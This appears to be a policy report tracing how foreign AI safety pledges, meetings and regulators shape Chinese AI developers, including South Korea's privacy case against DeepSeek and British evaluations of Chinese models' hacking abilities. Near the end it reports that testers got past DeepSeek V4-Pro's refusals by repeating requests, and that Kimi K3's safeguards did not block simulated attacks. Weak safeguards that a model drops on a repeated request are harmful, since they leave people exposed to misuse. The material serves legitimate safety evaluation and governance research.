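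The updated pledge, released at the same conference, had five more signatories: Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. It also had a seventh commitment, to take part in international exchanges on safety. The sixth commitment now mentioned misuse in high-risk settings but no longer named AI agents or robots.

DeepSeek's position is disputed. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader commenting on the newsletter edition called that misleading, arguing that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments. The comment is hard to verify, but Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which suggests that DeepSeek had not withdrawn.

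### The two texts compared

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) provides the AIIA's commitments in English. They overlap with the Seoul commitments on everyday safety work and differ most on what a company should do when a model turns out to be dangerous.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AIIA commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
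| Testing | Assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training; use internal and external red teams | Use expert red teams before a release or update; give priority to reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by a set date; report capabilities and limits | Disclose safety measures, capabilities and limits; no set document or date |
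| Thresholds | Define intolerable levels of severe risk and explain the choice | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting | In the extreme, do not develop or deploy | No such clause |
| Outside checks | Consider independent and government evaluations as appropriate; explain any outside involvement | Accept oversight by "all stakeholders"; no mention of independent evaluators |
| Open models | No specific clause | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects |
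| Security | Protect unreleased weights from hackers and insiders | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure; prepare for incidents |

The two pledges have similar transparency terms, under which a company should tell the public what its model can do and where it falls short. METR could list the companies that missed the Seoul pledge's deadline, but nobody can do the same for the AIIA pledge because no particular document is due under it.

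The "baselines" in the Chinese text could develop into thresholds. A baseline might be a level of danger that the company refuses to exceed, or a minimum standard for ordinary products. The text doesn't specify which, and it doesn't connect the baseline to a decision about release. Suppose a test showed that a new Alibaba model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Under the Seoul text, a signatory would have to reduce the risk or withhold the model. Alibaba signed only the Chinese text, which would require it to test the model, manage the risks and tell the public about them, but would still allow it to release the model.

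On other subjects, the AIIA pledge requires more than the Seoul one. Its clause on open-source projects is vague, but it covers the way many Chinese companies release their models. Seoul's clause on guarding *unreleased* weights is of little use once a company has published them. The AIIA pledge also has fuller requirements on poisoned training data and on responding to security incidents, which a company's customers would want anyway.

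Singer attributes the missing red lines to politics. China wants to use AI to boost its economy, and after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, its government was trying to show that it would not overregulate. Firm limits might have sent the wrong signal. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI did set red lines for several severe risks in a July 2025 framework. But the lab is state-backed and has not signed the Seoul commitments, and the framework is only a guideline for other developers.

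### The 2026 pledge on AI agents

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another set of AIIA commitments, this time on the safety of AI agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. This pledge has attracted much less attention abroad than the 2024 pledge, and its timing is the best clue to its origin.

The pledge came three months before Singapore's second meeting and five months before the companion report on agents, so neither can have prompted it. The Seoul text doesn't mention agents, but the AIIA's 2024 commitments named them as a subject for safety research. Concordia AI also treats the pledge as work that began before OpenClaw's popularity alarmed Chinese officials.

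Chinese companies also have domestic reasons to sign safety pledges. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) that an industry ministry official called for stronger self-regulation at the AIIA's annual plenary in Beijing on 3 February. CAICT's president made the same point in his priorities for the year. China's cybersecurity standards committee had also put agent safety among its six AI safety priorities for 2026, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

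If ideas moved between the agent pledge and Singapore, they probably moved from China to Singapore. Hu Naying of CAICT, who also holds a post in the AIIA, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

### Did Seoul prompt the Chinese pledges?

The case that Seoul influenced the 2024 commitments is much stronger. Singer points to similar promises and "sometimes identical language", and concludes there are good reasons to think Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. For example, Seoul's signatories agree to report a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and the AIIA's signatories agree to give clear information about a model's capabilities, "applicable fields" and limitations. Both lists of promises end with using AI to help solve society's greatest problems.

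The timing also fits, since the AIIA's pledge came seven months after the summit and the industry's leading companies knew about the foreign pledge. Singer also argues that Beijing often gives an international idea Chinese roots before accepting it. He sees a precedent in 2023, when China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. The AIIA text describes self-discipline as "key to earning the trust of the global community", which suggests that its drafters had foreign readers in mind.

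But Singer infers the link between the two pledges from their texts and quotes no drafter who confirms it. An AI Frontiers article makes the same comparison, but Singer co-wrote it, so it isn't independent support. Concordia AI, which follows the Chinese debate closely, says only that the two pledges share similarities.

The shared wording is also weaker evidence than it looks. The closest matches are with Seoul's opening list of "best practices", which largely repeats voluntary commitments that American AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. A drafter at CAICT could have taken the same phrases from the American text. When CAICT asked signatories for details in 2025, it cited as examples OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, which were first published before the Seoul summit. CAICT was clearly learning from abroad, but it may have learned as much from American companies'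 websites as from anything Britain and South Korea hosted.

The AIIA also did not need a foreign example to ask companies for a pledge. Singer himself notes that its working groups produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that sign an AIIA text can therefore reasonably expect regulation to follow, which gives them a reason to be involved early. Between Seoul and the AIIA's pledge, the Communist Party's leadership also called for a system to supervise AI safety, and the cybersecurity standards committee published a national framework.

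Such pacts are still routine in China. In July 2026, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud arm and 27 other companies signed one on how AI agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. A company with that attitude would sign a pledge at the request of a ministry-backed body whether or not there had been a summit in Seoul.

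Seoul probably helped shape the 2024 text, as did American sources, but the reasons for having a pledge and for signing it were mostly Chinese. This influence on a document is more than has been shown so far for Singapore or the International AI Safety Report. However, the drafters adopted the promises that companies could easily keep and left out the most demanding part of what Britain and South Korea had asked for, the duty to hold back a dangerous model.

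The domestic pledge may also have made companies more willing to sign the foreign one. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the AIIA's commitments in December 2024 and the Seoul commitments about six weeks later. Joining a list kept by the British government would have carried less political risk once a ministry-backed body had supported similar promises. If the companies reasoned this way, an organiser who wants more Chinese signatures on an international pledge might do better to approach CAICT before the companies.

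## How the Chinese state and industry bodies stand between the meetings and the companies

CAICT can test products and draft guidance for companies, but it can't stop them from releasing a model. Nor can most of the other Chinese experts whom foreign hosts have met. DeepSeek and Moonshot had no listed contributor at either Singapore meeting, so an idea discussed there would probably have to reach them indirectly:

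1. A Chinese expert hears the idea at a foreign meeting or reads it in a report.
2. The expert, or the institute that employs them, recommends it to officials.
3. A ministry or standards committee writes it into a framework, standard or rule.
4. A regulator requires companies to comply, or an industry body asks them to.

The public evidence is good for the first step and gets thinner at each later one.

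### Who has authority over a Chinese developer

| Body | Main role | Hold over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Represents Chinese institutions abroad and advises the government | None |
| CAICT | Tests products and drafts guidance; belongs to CnAISDA | Can recommend |
| AIIA | Coordinates voluntary pledges under the industry ministry's guidance | Can ask for a signature and follow up |
| TC260 | Writes national cybersecurity standards | Can define the risks and standards that officials work with |
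| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, data and algorithms | Can require a security assessment and clear a service for launch |

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States: the people who can test advanced models are mostly not the people with the power to act on the results. In China, CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI have the testing skills. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad, but it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI.

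The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the closest thing China has to a gatekeeper for AI. Generative AI services get clearance mainly through its registration system, and developers of large foundation models must undergo a security assessment. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI aimed these assessments mainly at politically sensitive output, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. The head of the CAC is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, which fits that priority.

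Beijing could therefore make companies test for dangerous capabilities by adding those tests to the existing assessment, but it would have to find someone competent to judge the results. Even then, a system built to approve services might not cover a developer's decision to publish a model's weights, which many foreign scientists worry about most.

CAC staff are also missing from both lists of contributors to the Singapore meetings, although the second includes two people from CAICT. The best substitute is probably Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who sat on Singapore's steering committee. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. The foreign ministry also relies on his institute for advice. If he recommended an idea from the meetings, officials would listen, but there is no public record of what he has recommended.

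### How foreign summits helped to create CnAISDA

Singer, Elmgren and Guest drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions, including those with foreign AI safety institutes, and that it also advised the government. As of June 2025, its website seemed to exist only in English, and it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA does not test models, though several of its members do.

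Foreign summits contributed a good deal to CnAISDA's founding. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, and some leading Chinese experts began to want a Chinese counterpart. In June 2024, at a conference in Beijing, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised the possibility. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role. That September, Yi Zeng showed a slide at the UN that named a network much like the one eventually formed. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit.

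The creation of CnAISDA is the clearest case of a summit influencing Chinese institutions. CnAISDA is a counterpart to the British and American institutes, and it could not have had that role without them. Britain was only partly responsible, because the United States announced its institute at the same time and Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. But the Bletchley summit gave those scientists a reason to organise and a model that officials could recognise.

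This does not amount to influence over companies. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions. They found that the network had not yet led to substantial domestic safety policy, particularly on rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models. The arrangement suits a government that wants both international standing and fast growth, because it sends respected professors abroad without placing any obligations on companies such as Alibaba.

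CnAISDA's members also choose what to pass on. The English version of the statement that the network shared in Paris calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. This may just be a loose translation, but the difference matters to developers because a company can use a threshold to decide when to stop, which it can't do with a general call for warnings.

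Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced the network. In a newspaper article about the launch, she urged the major AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks, but she also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She accepted that such models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find. So a host could have an enthusiastic Chinese partner who disagrees with it about the practice it most wants to change.

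Middle powers have some contacts that Washington lacks. Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on red teaming, and Britain's institute has approached Chinese organisations. The Beijing Academy is an awkward partner for Americans because the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025. The Asia Society says American officials have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. If that community gains influence at home, Singapore and Britain will already know the people in it.

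### Following one idea: AI under human control

The risk that people lose control of an AI system was the main subject of the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. It now also appears in Chinese official documents, so it is a good topic to trace from the meetings to the companies.

| Date | Document or event | What it contains | Link to a foreign meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry's ethical norms | A call to keep AI under human control at all times | None known; two years before Bletchley |
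| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Recognition that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Documented: China signed it |
| July 2024 | Communist Party plenum decision | A goal of setting up a system to supervise AI safety | Plausible |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's Paris statement | Scientific agreement on red lines; warnings of catastrophic risk | Documented: presented beside the Paris summit |
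| April 2025 | Study session of the party's Politburo | Plans for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response | Plausible |
| September 2025 | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Loss of control, misuse for weapons and hacking, and a system for grading risks | Plausible |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | Laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control | Plausible |

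The science ministry had already adopted the principle in 2021, before the dialogues began, so foreign scientists did not teach Beijing there to worry about losing control of AI. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published the 2021 norms and later signed two of the first three IDAIS statements, so he may have taken the idea to the dialogues himself.

Foreign meetings could still have helped make a broad principle more specific. The 2021 norms set out a general principle of human control, while Framework 2.0 lists particular dangers and grades them, which is closer to how scientists at the dialogues discuss risk. Two CAICT employees signed the IDAIS statement at a meeting in Shanghai two months before TC260 released Framework 2.0. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their own framework for frontier risks in the same month as the meeting.

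But two months is a short time to change a national document, and TC260 had issued the first version of its framework in September 2024. The committee's drafters could also have read American companies' safety policies, as CAICT evidently did. Showing that the Shanghai meeting mattered would require an account from a drafter, or a passage in the framework that matches the statement but no other source available at the time.

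The Politburo session raises a similar problem. Singer and colleagues suggest that the group behind CnAISDA may have been influencing Xi's thinking, which is plausible because several members had been advising officials for years. The session's plans have also lasted, since Xi listed almost the same measures in Shanghai 15 months later, according to The Straits Times. However, he didn't say which company would have to monitor what.

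The meetings' influence is hard to trace as far as the developers. The Asia Society describes Framework 2.0 as the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. DeepSeek can see from it which dangers officials recognise, but the classification doesn't by itself make the company test for them or delay a release when a test goes badly. That would probably take a decision by the CAC, and the Asia Society found that, as of mid-2026, Beijing still had no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

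### A British-commissioned report in a Beijing think tank

The International AI Safety Report provides a better-documented link, though to foreign policy rather than to rules for companies. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on how China and the United States might coexist. *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that the essay cites the safety report as evidence that general-purpose AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks has become a global issue.

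A respected Chinese institute cited the report in an argument about national policy, so the report has reached at least the people who write for officials. For Britain, this is better evidence than a translated summary or a university notice.

CICIR used the British-commissioned report to help support its argument that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards effective governance. That argument would leave the host countries without a leading role.

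In the same week, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued instead that AI governance can't become a closed club of a few technological powers and has to include developing countries. Chinese experts evidently disagree about how much the superpowers should settle between themselves, and a middle power will find some of these experts easier to work with than others.

### Why Beijing and the companies would take part

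Chinese companies have a commercial reason to care about foreign opinion. Siemens and other foreign firms adopted Chinese open models in 2026, and more are interested because the models are cheap and easy to adapt. Washington may also have given foreign governments and companies a reason to look at Chinese alternatives when it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Having safety tests that buyers recognise helps a developer win those customers.

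Shared standards could also make it cheaper to sell abroad. If Singapore, Britain and China tested AI agents in similar ways, Alibaba wouldn't have to prepare separate evidence for each market. Agent identification is an early example. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that Ant International, a payments firm with its roots in China's Ant Group, is working with Mastercard, Visa and Singapore's central bank on ways to identify agents and decide which ones to trust. An agent that can't prove who authorised a purchase will be hard to sell, so Ant International has a commercial reason to take part, whether or not anyone is worried about catastrophe.

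The Chinese government would rather help write such standards than receive them from others. In Geneva in July 2026, CAICT launched an initiative inviting organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating foundation models, according to Brookings. If foreign laboratories join, CAICT will learn how others test models and may get some of its own methods accepted abroad. Those benefits would give it a reason to send people to Singapore even if it did not intend to bring any rules back to China.

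### Why they might hold back

On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the outputs of American models. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about them. Beijing called the accusation groundless, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

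The accusation makes a scientific dialogue riskier for those companies. Suppose a Moonshot engineer describes how her team trained a model to refuse dangerous requests. An American participant might ask where the training examples came from, and her answer could be used in a legal complaint or to argue for tighter export controls. Her employer might reasonably prefer that a professor go instead. But a company that felt wrongly accused might value a meeting where it could be judged on its technical work, especially one outside the United States.

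Secrecy makes each side suspicious of the other. According to the Asia Society, Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a model without access to it, and people in Washington can easily take this as an attempt to get American technology. Beijing sees American laboratories working closely with their government and suspects that they are becoming part of its security apparatus. As a result, even a discussion about testing methods can look like intelligence gathering.

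Who wrote a text also matters. Cai wants China and the United States to exchange methods for evaluating models and reporting incidents, but she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines. A document from Singapore or from Bengio's international team therefore has an advantage over an American one.

The hosts may have weakened that advantage. In November 2026 Singapore, South Korea and Britain, but not Canada, were among nine countries that joined the United States in a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology and supply chains. etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) describes the declaration as a response to technological competition with China, and reports that China's foreign ministry objected to closed "small circles" in AI. Chinese scientists may well keep attending, since Beijing has long known that Britain and South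 Korea are American allies. But the declaration makes it harder for any of the three signatories to present itself as neutral.

### What the US-China dialogue had produced by November

Talks between the US and Chinese governments could matter far more to Chinese companies than any middle power's meeting, because Beijing can give those companies orders. The first round on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year the two presidents agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and then the talks lapsed.

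Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart the talks. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. That aim directly concerns Chinese developers of open-weight models. If Beijing ever agreed to restrict the release of such models, it would be doing what the signatories of the London IDAIS statement could only ask for.

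Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first new round in September as part of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Days later the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and the White House said the dialogue would meet again by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

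On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was the agenda item closest to what companies do. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the exchange to take place through a new dialogue that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance.

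The results reported from that meeting, on 19 November, were more modest:

- China's account promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.
- Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported.
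- Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

None of this requires a company to test a model. A promise about military decisions could be very important without changing how Zhipu releases its next model. Chinese companies probably took more notice of the American commerce department's decision that same week to tighten limits on their remote access to advanced chips.

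The working-level dialogue was due to continue on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It was better suited to an exchange about testing than a presidential summit, which leaves little time for evaluation methods.

The talks also lack people from the companies. Lim and Kok identify this as a gap in the incident channel, and quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage. Officials could use the channel to tell Beijing that a Chinese model had caused trouble abroad, but somebody would still have to find out from the developer what had gone wrong.

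### Shanghai and the UN as rival venues

China has also been building its own venue. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Countries including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The organisation's stated purpose is for members to consult and cooperate so that AI develops in a "healthy and orderly" way.

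The organisation could be a more comfortable place for a Chinese company to show that it cooperates internationally, because the headquarters is in Shanghai, the Chinese government approves, and many member countries are potential customers. But a body of governments that wants to spread the use of AI is unlikely to question how Moonshot releases its models or bring Moonshot's engineers together with Anthropic's. It competes with Singapore's meetings for attention more than it duplicates their work.

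The UN is a more serious rival to the British report. Its scientific panel of 40 experts, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Like the British report, it sets out evidence and makes no policy recommendations. In late September, Beijing repeated that the UN should have a central place in AI governance and promised to keep talking to Washington, according to *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua.

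The panel also has a link to Chinese industry that the British report lacks. One of its two Chinese members is Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). He doesn't represent the company, but Alibaba may be more receptive to a finding he helped write than to one from a panel he wasn't part of.

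The UN process also has weaknesses. Its panel had only a few months to write the first report, and the General Assembly has so far scheduled just one more session of the accompanying talks between governments, in New York in May 2027. The countries taking part have very different concerns. In consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The talks may therefore be slow to reach the details of testing open-weight models.

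Participants in a July discussion that Brookings helped to organise thought the UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report were converging on many of the same risks. Bengio has a leading role in both, so this isn't quite independent confirmation. But the overlap suggests a use for the British work, because evidence that Bengio's writers collect for one report can help the other, and Beijing may find the same finding easier to accept in a UN report.

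### Singapore's call for common ground

On 24 September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister of state, spoke at a forum run by an organisation that promotes ties between Singapore and China. He said countries didn't need to regulate AI in the same way, but did need common ground on "evaluation, safeguards, incident reporting and communication". Lee sets out what he meant:

- **Evaluation:** credible tests of what a model can do, and more agreement on what to measure, especially for hacking, biology and models that act on their own.
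- **Safeguards:** agreement on when a test result should trigger extra protection, such as limits on access or on the tools a model can use.
- **Incidents:** arrangements for sharing information about serious failures, with channels that stay open when competition is intense.

This closely resembles the agenda of the US-China talks, but Singapore can't claim to have set it. Bessent had described the incident channel four days earlier, and Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua, had called for exchanges on evaluation and incident reporting in May. Tan was supporting ideas that already had backers in Washington and Beijing.

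Tan's second item, a shared rule about when safeguards must begin, goes further than what Washington and Beijing have announced. It would limit what a developer could release, much like the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. Tan called for governments to agree on it. If Beijing accepted such a rule, the CAC could apply it to DeepSeek even if DeepSeek had never sent anyone to Singapore.

The hosts are therefore still useful, though the larger venues change what the hosts can offer. An incident channel needs a definition of an incident, and an exchange about testing needs methods that both sides trust, but the United States and China have shown little sign that they will settle such technical details by themselves. The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report contain material on these questions that Chinese scientists have already reviewed, so officials could borrow it without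 either government having to accept the other's draft.

So far, nobody has publicly documented that the negotiators have done so. The Asia Society suggests starting the technical talks from TC260's Framework 2.0 instead, because it is China's own document and already covers weapons, hacking and loss of control. Negotiators could use both, taking the list of risks from the Chinese framework and ways to measure them from the international texts. If the incident channel adopts a definition from one of the international texts, or if the CAC adds one of their tests to its security assessment, the connection should be fairly easy to check from the wording.

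## Testing and market access compared with hosting a dialogue

The host countries can act without waiting for Beijing to put a safety test into its own rules. They have app users, public contracts and expert testers, and Chinese developers want some of these. A regulator can keep a company from gaining new users until it changes something, while the organiser of a dialogue can only withhold an invitation.

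| Tool | What the company wants | What the state controls | Known change by a Chinese developer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy enforcement (South Korea) | New users for its app | Whether the app can lawfully handle Koreans' data | DeepSeek changed how it handled data | About ten weeks from suspension to return |
| Limits on government devices (Canada, parts of the British government) | Users in the public sector | What staff may install or open | None | |
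| Safety testing (Britain) | Evidence that buyers will trust | Expert testers and what they publish | None | |
| Joint tests of AI agents (Singapore and South Korea) | Business customers | Test methods that others may adopt | None | |
| A regional base (Singapore) | Offices, customers and public users | Public contracts, grants and regulation | None | |

### South Korea's case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek had no representative in South Korea when it launched its chatbot there on 15 January 2025, so the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the national privacy regulator, emailed its first questions to the company. DeepSeek later admitted that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched worldwide, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), which relies largely on the commission's own releases. The commission also sought the company's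 cooperation through diplomatic channels, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*.

On 15 February, at the commission's recommendation, DeepSeek removed its app from Apple's and Google's Korean app stores. Two days later, the commission said in a release quoted by The Korea Times (2025) that the company planned to resume service "once necessary improvements are made". DeepSeek therefore knew from the start that it could return, and roughly how.

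The suspension stopped only new downloads. People could still use the app if they already had it, or use the website, as Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* explains. The commission could only urge them not to enter personal information.

The commission's most serious finding was that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud company, without asking for consent. DeepSeek said it used the service to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The commission replied that neither purpose required sending the prompts. DeepSeek had already dealt with many of the problems by the time the commission published its findings on 24 April.

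| Problem | What DeepSeek did | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users couldn't refuse to let DeepSeek train on their prompts | Added an opt-out | 17 March |
| The privacy policy was only in Chinese and English, and left out items that Korean law requires | Submitted a full Korean version | 28 March |
| The policy claimed the right to collect users' typing patterns | Said it had never collected them, and revised the policy | During the inspection |
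| New users faced no age check | Added one | During the inspection |
| DeepSeek sent prompts to Volcano Engine | Blocked new transfers | 10 April |

Christakis and Raj date the block on transfers to 10 April, as does CADE's *Privacy violations*, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives 10 March. Christakis and Raj also say DeepSeek had named a local representative by late February, but the commission was still recommending in April that it appoint one.

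The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had already transferred and establish a legal basis for sending data abroad. If the company accepted within ten days, the recommendations would have the force of an order, and it would have 60 days to report what it had done. If it refused, the commission could open a formal investigation or take other measures, according to *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea* (Lee, 2025).

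DeepSeek's app returned on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension. Christakis and Raj write that the company accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them only in part. The commission planned at least two follow-up checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, when the commission presented it in the final round of a competition for good public administration. An agency in such a competition has reason to describe its case as a success, so the dated changes are better evidence than the commission's own judgment.

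### Why DeepSeek complied in Seoul and not in Rome

Nam Seok, the official who announced the findings, insisted that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily. If so, the commission may have relied more on persuasion than on force. But European regulators raised similar complaints in the same months and got much less.

Italy's privacy regulator wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. The company replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that EU law did not apply to it. It also removed its app from Italian stores. On 30 January, Italy banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, and the ban was still in force a year later. In May 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or bring its data transfers into line with the law. DeepSeek did neither. The commissioner then reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal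 content, but both companies kept it in their German stores (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

The opt-out is the best evidence that DeepSeek changed its practices because of South Korea's action. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that DeepSeek introduced it after the commission complained. According to Christakis and Raj, the European version still had no opt-out in January 2026. If DeepSeek had simply become more careful about privacy, Europeans would presumably have got the opt-out too.

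Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons for the difference: the Korean commission's record of tough enforcement, Korea's stricter rules on local representatives, and the value of the Korean market to DeepSeek. These are inferences, since DeepSeek has not given its reasons. Christakis and Raj also note that the company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees. A small company facing a dozen regulators may have dealt first with the one that gave it a clear list of changes to make and a way to return to the market.

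Under the four-link test, the evidence here is a dated change in conduct, a demand that matches it, and a comparison market where the change did not happen. No other action by the four host countries comes as close to proving influence over a Chinese developer.

But the case concerned personal data rather than catastrophic risk. The commission asked where people's prompts went, not whether DeepSeek's model could help someone write malware or make a pathogen. The corrections were also easy to make. DeepSeek could add an opt-out without delaying a model or making it less capable, so its compliance is weak evidence of how it would respond to a regulator that wanted a release postponed.

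The commission has made harsher demands of other companies. In a January 2025 case about the payment service Kakao Pay, it ordered the destruction of an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. Such an order would achieve little against an open-weight model, because people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

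Governments can also refuse to use a product themselves. On 7 February 2025 Canada's chief information officer recommended that federal departments restrict DeepSeek's chatbot, and the agency that runs IT for 43 of them blocked it on the mobile devices it manages. Britain's cybersecurity centre left the decision to individuals but warned that their data would go to China, and the Department for Work and Pensions barred its staff from using DeepSeek. These steps protected government data. But a ban gives a company a reason to change only if the company knows what would end it, and there is no sign that DeepSeek changed anything to have these limits lifted.

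### British tests of Chinese models

Testing can be a service that developers value. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the British institute works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before a system is in wide use. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. A company that works with the institute in this way gets expert help, and the institute sees its models early.

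No Chinese developer is known to have a similar arrangement. In July 2026 the institute published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking abilities, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covered Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and used two kinds of test:

- The testers gave each model 70 short tasks, from ones that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.
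- They then set the models loose in a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse.

V4-Pro's safeguards made it refuse only a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

The institute reports no help from either company and did not need any, because the weights were public and it could run both models without the developers' own services. It planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 only after the weights came out, which suggests that Moonshot had not offered early access.

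The K3 results came from a joint evaluation with the American centre CAISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block any of this work. The article does not mention any cooperation from Moonshot or any response to the findings.

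Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks over its hacking ability, the month after the British study of GLM-5.2. The study could have contributed to the delay, but no public evidence connects the two.

The British results came too late to change the models tested, and may have helped sell them. A customer who reads that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking at the time also learns that it is good with software. The institute also estimated that a long test run cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for similar American models.

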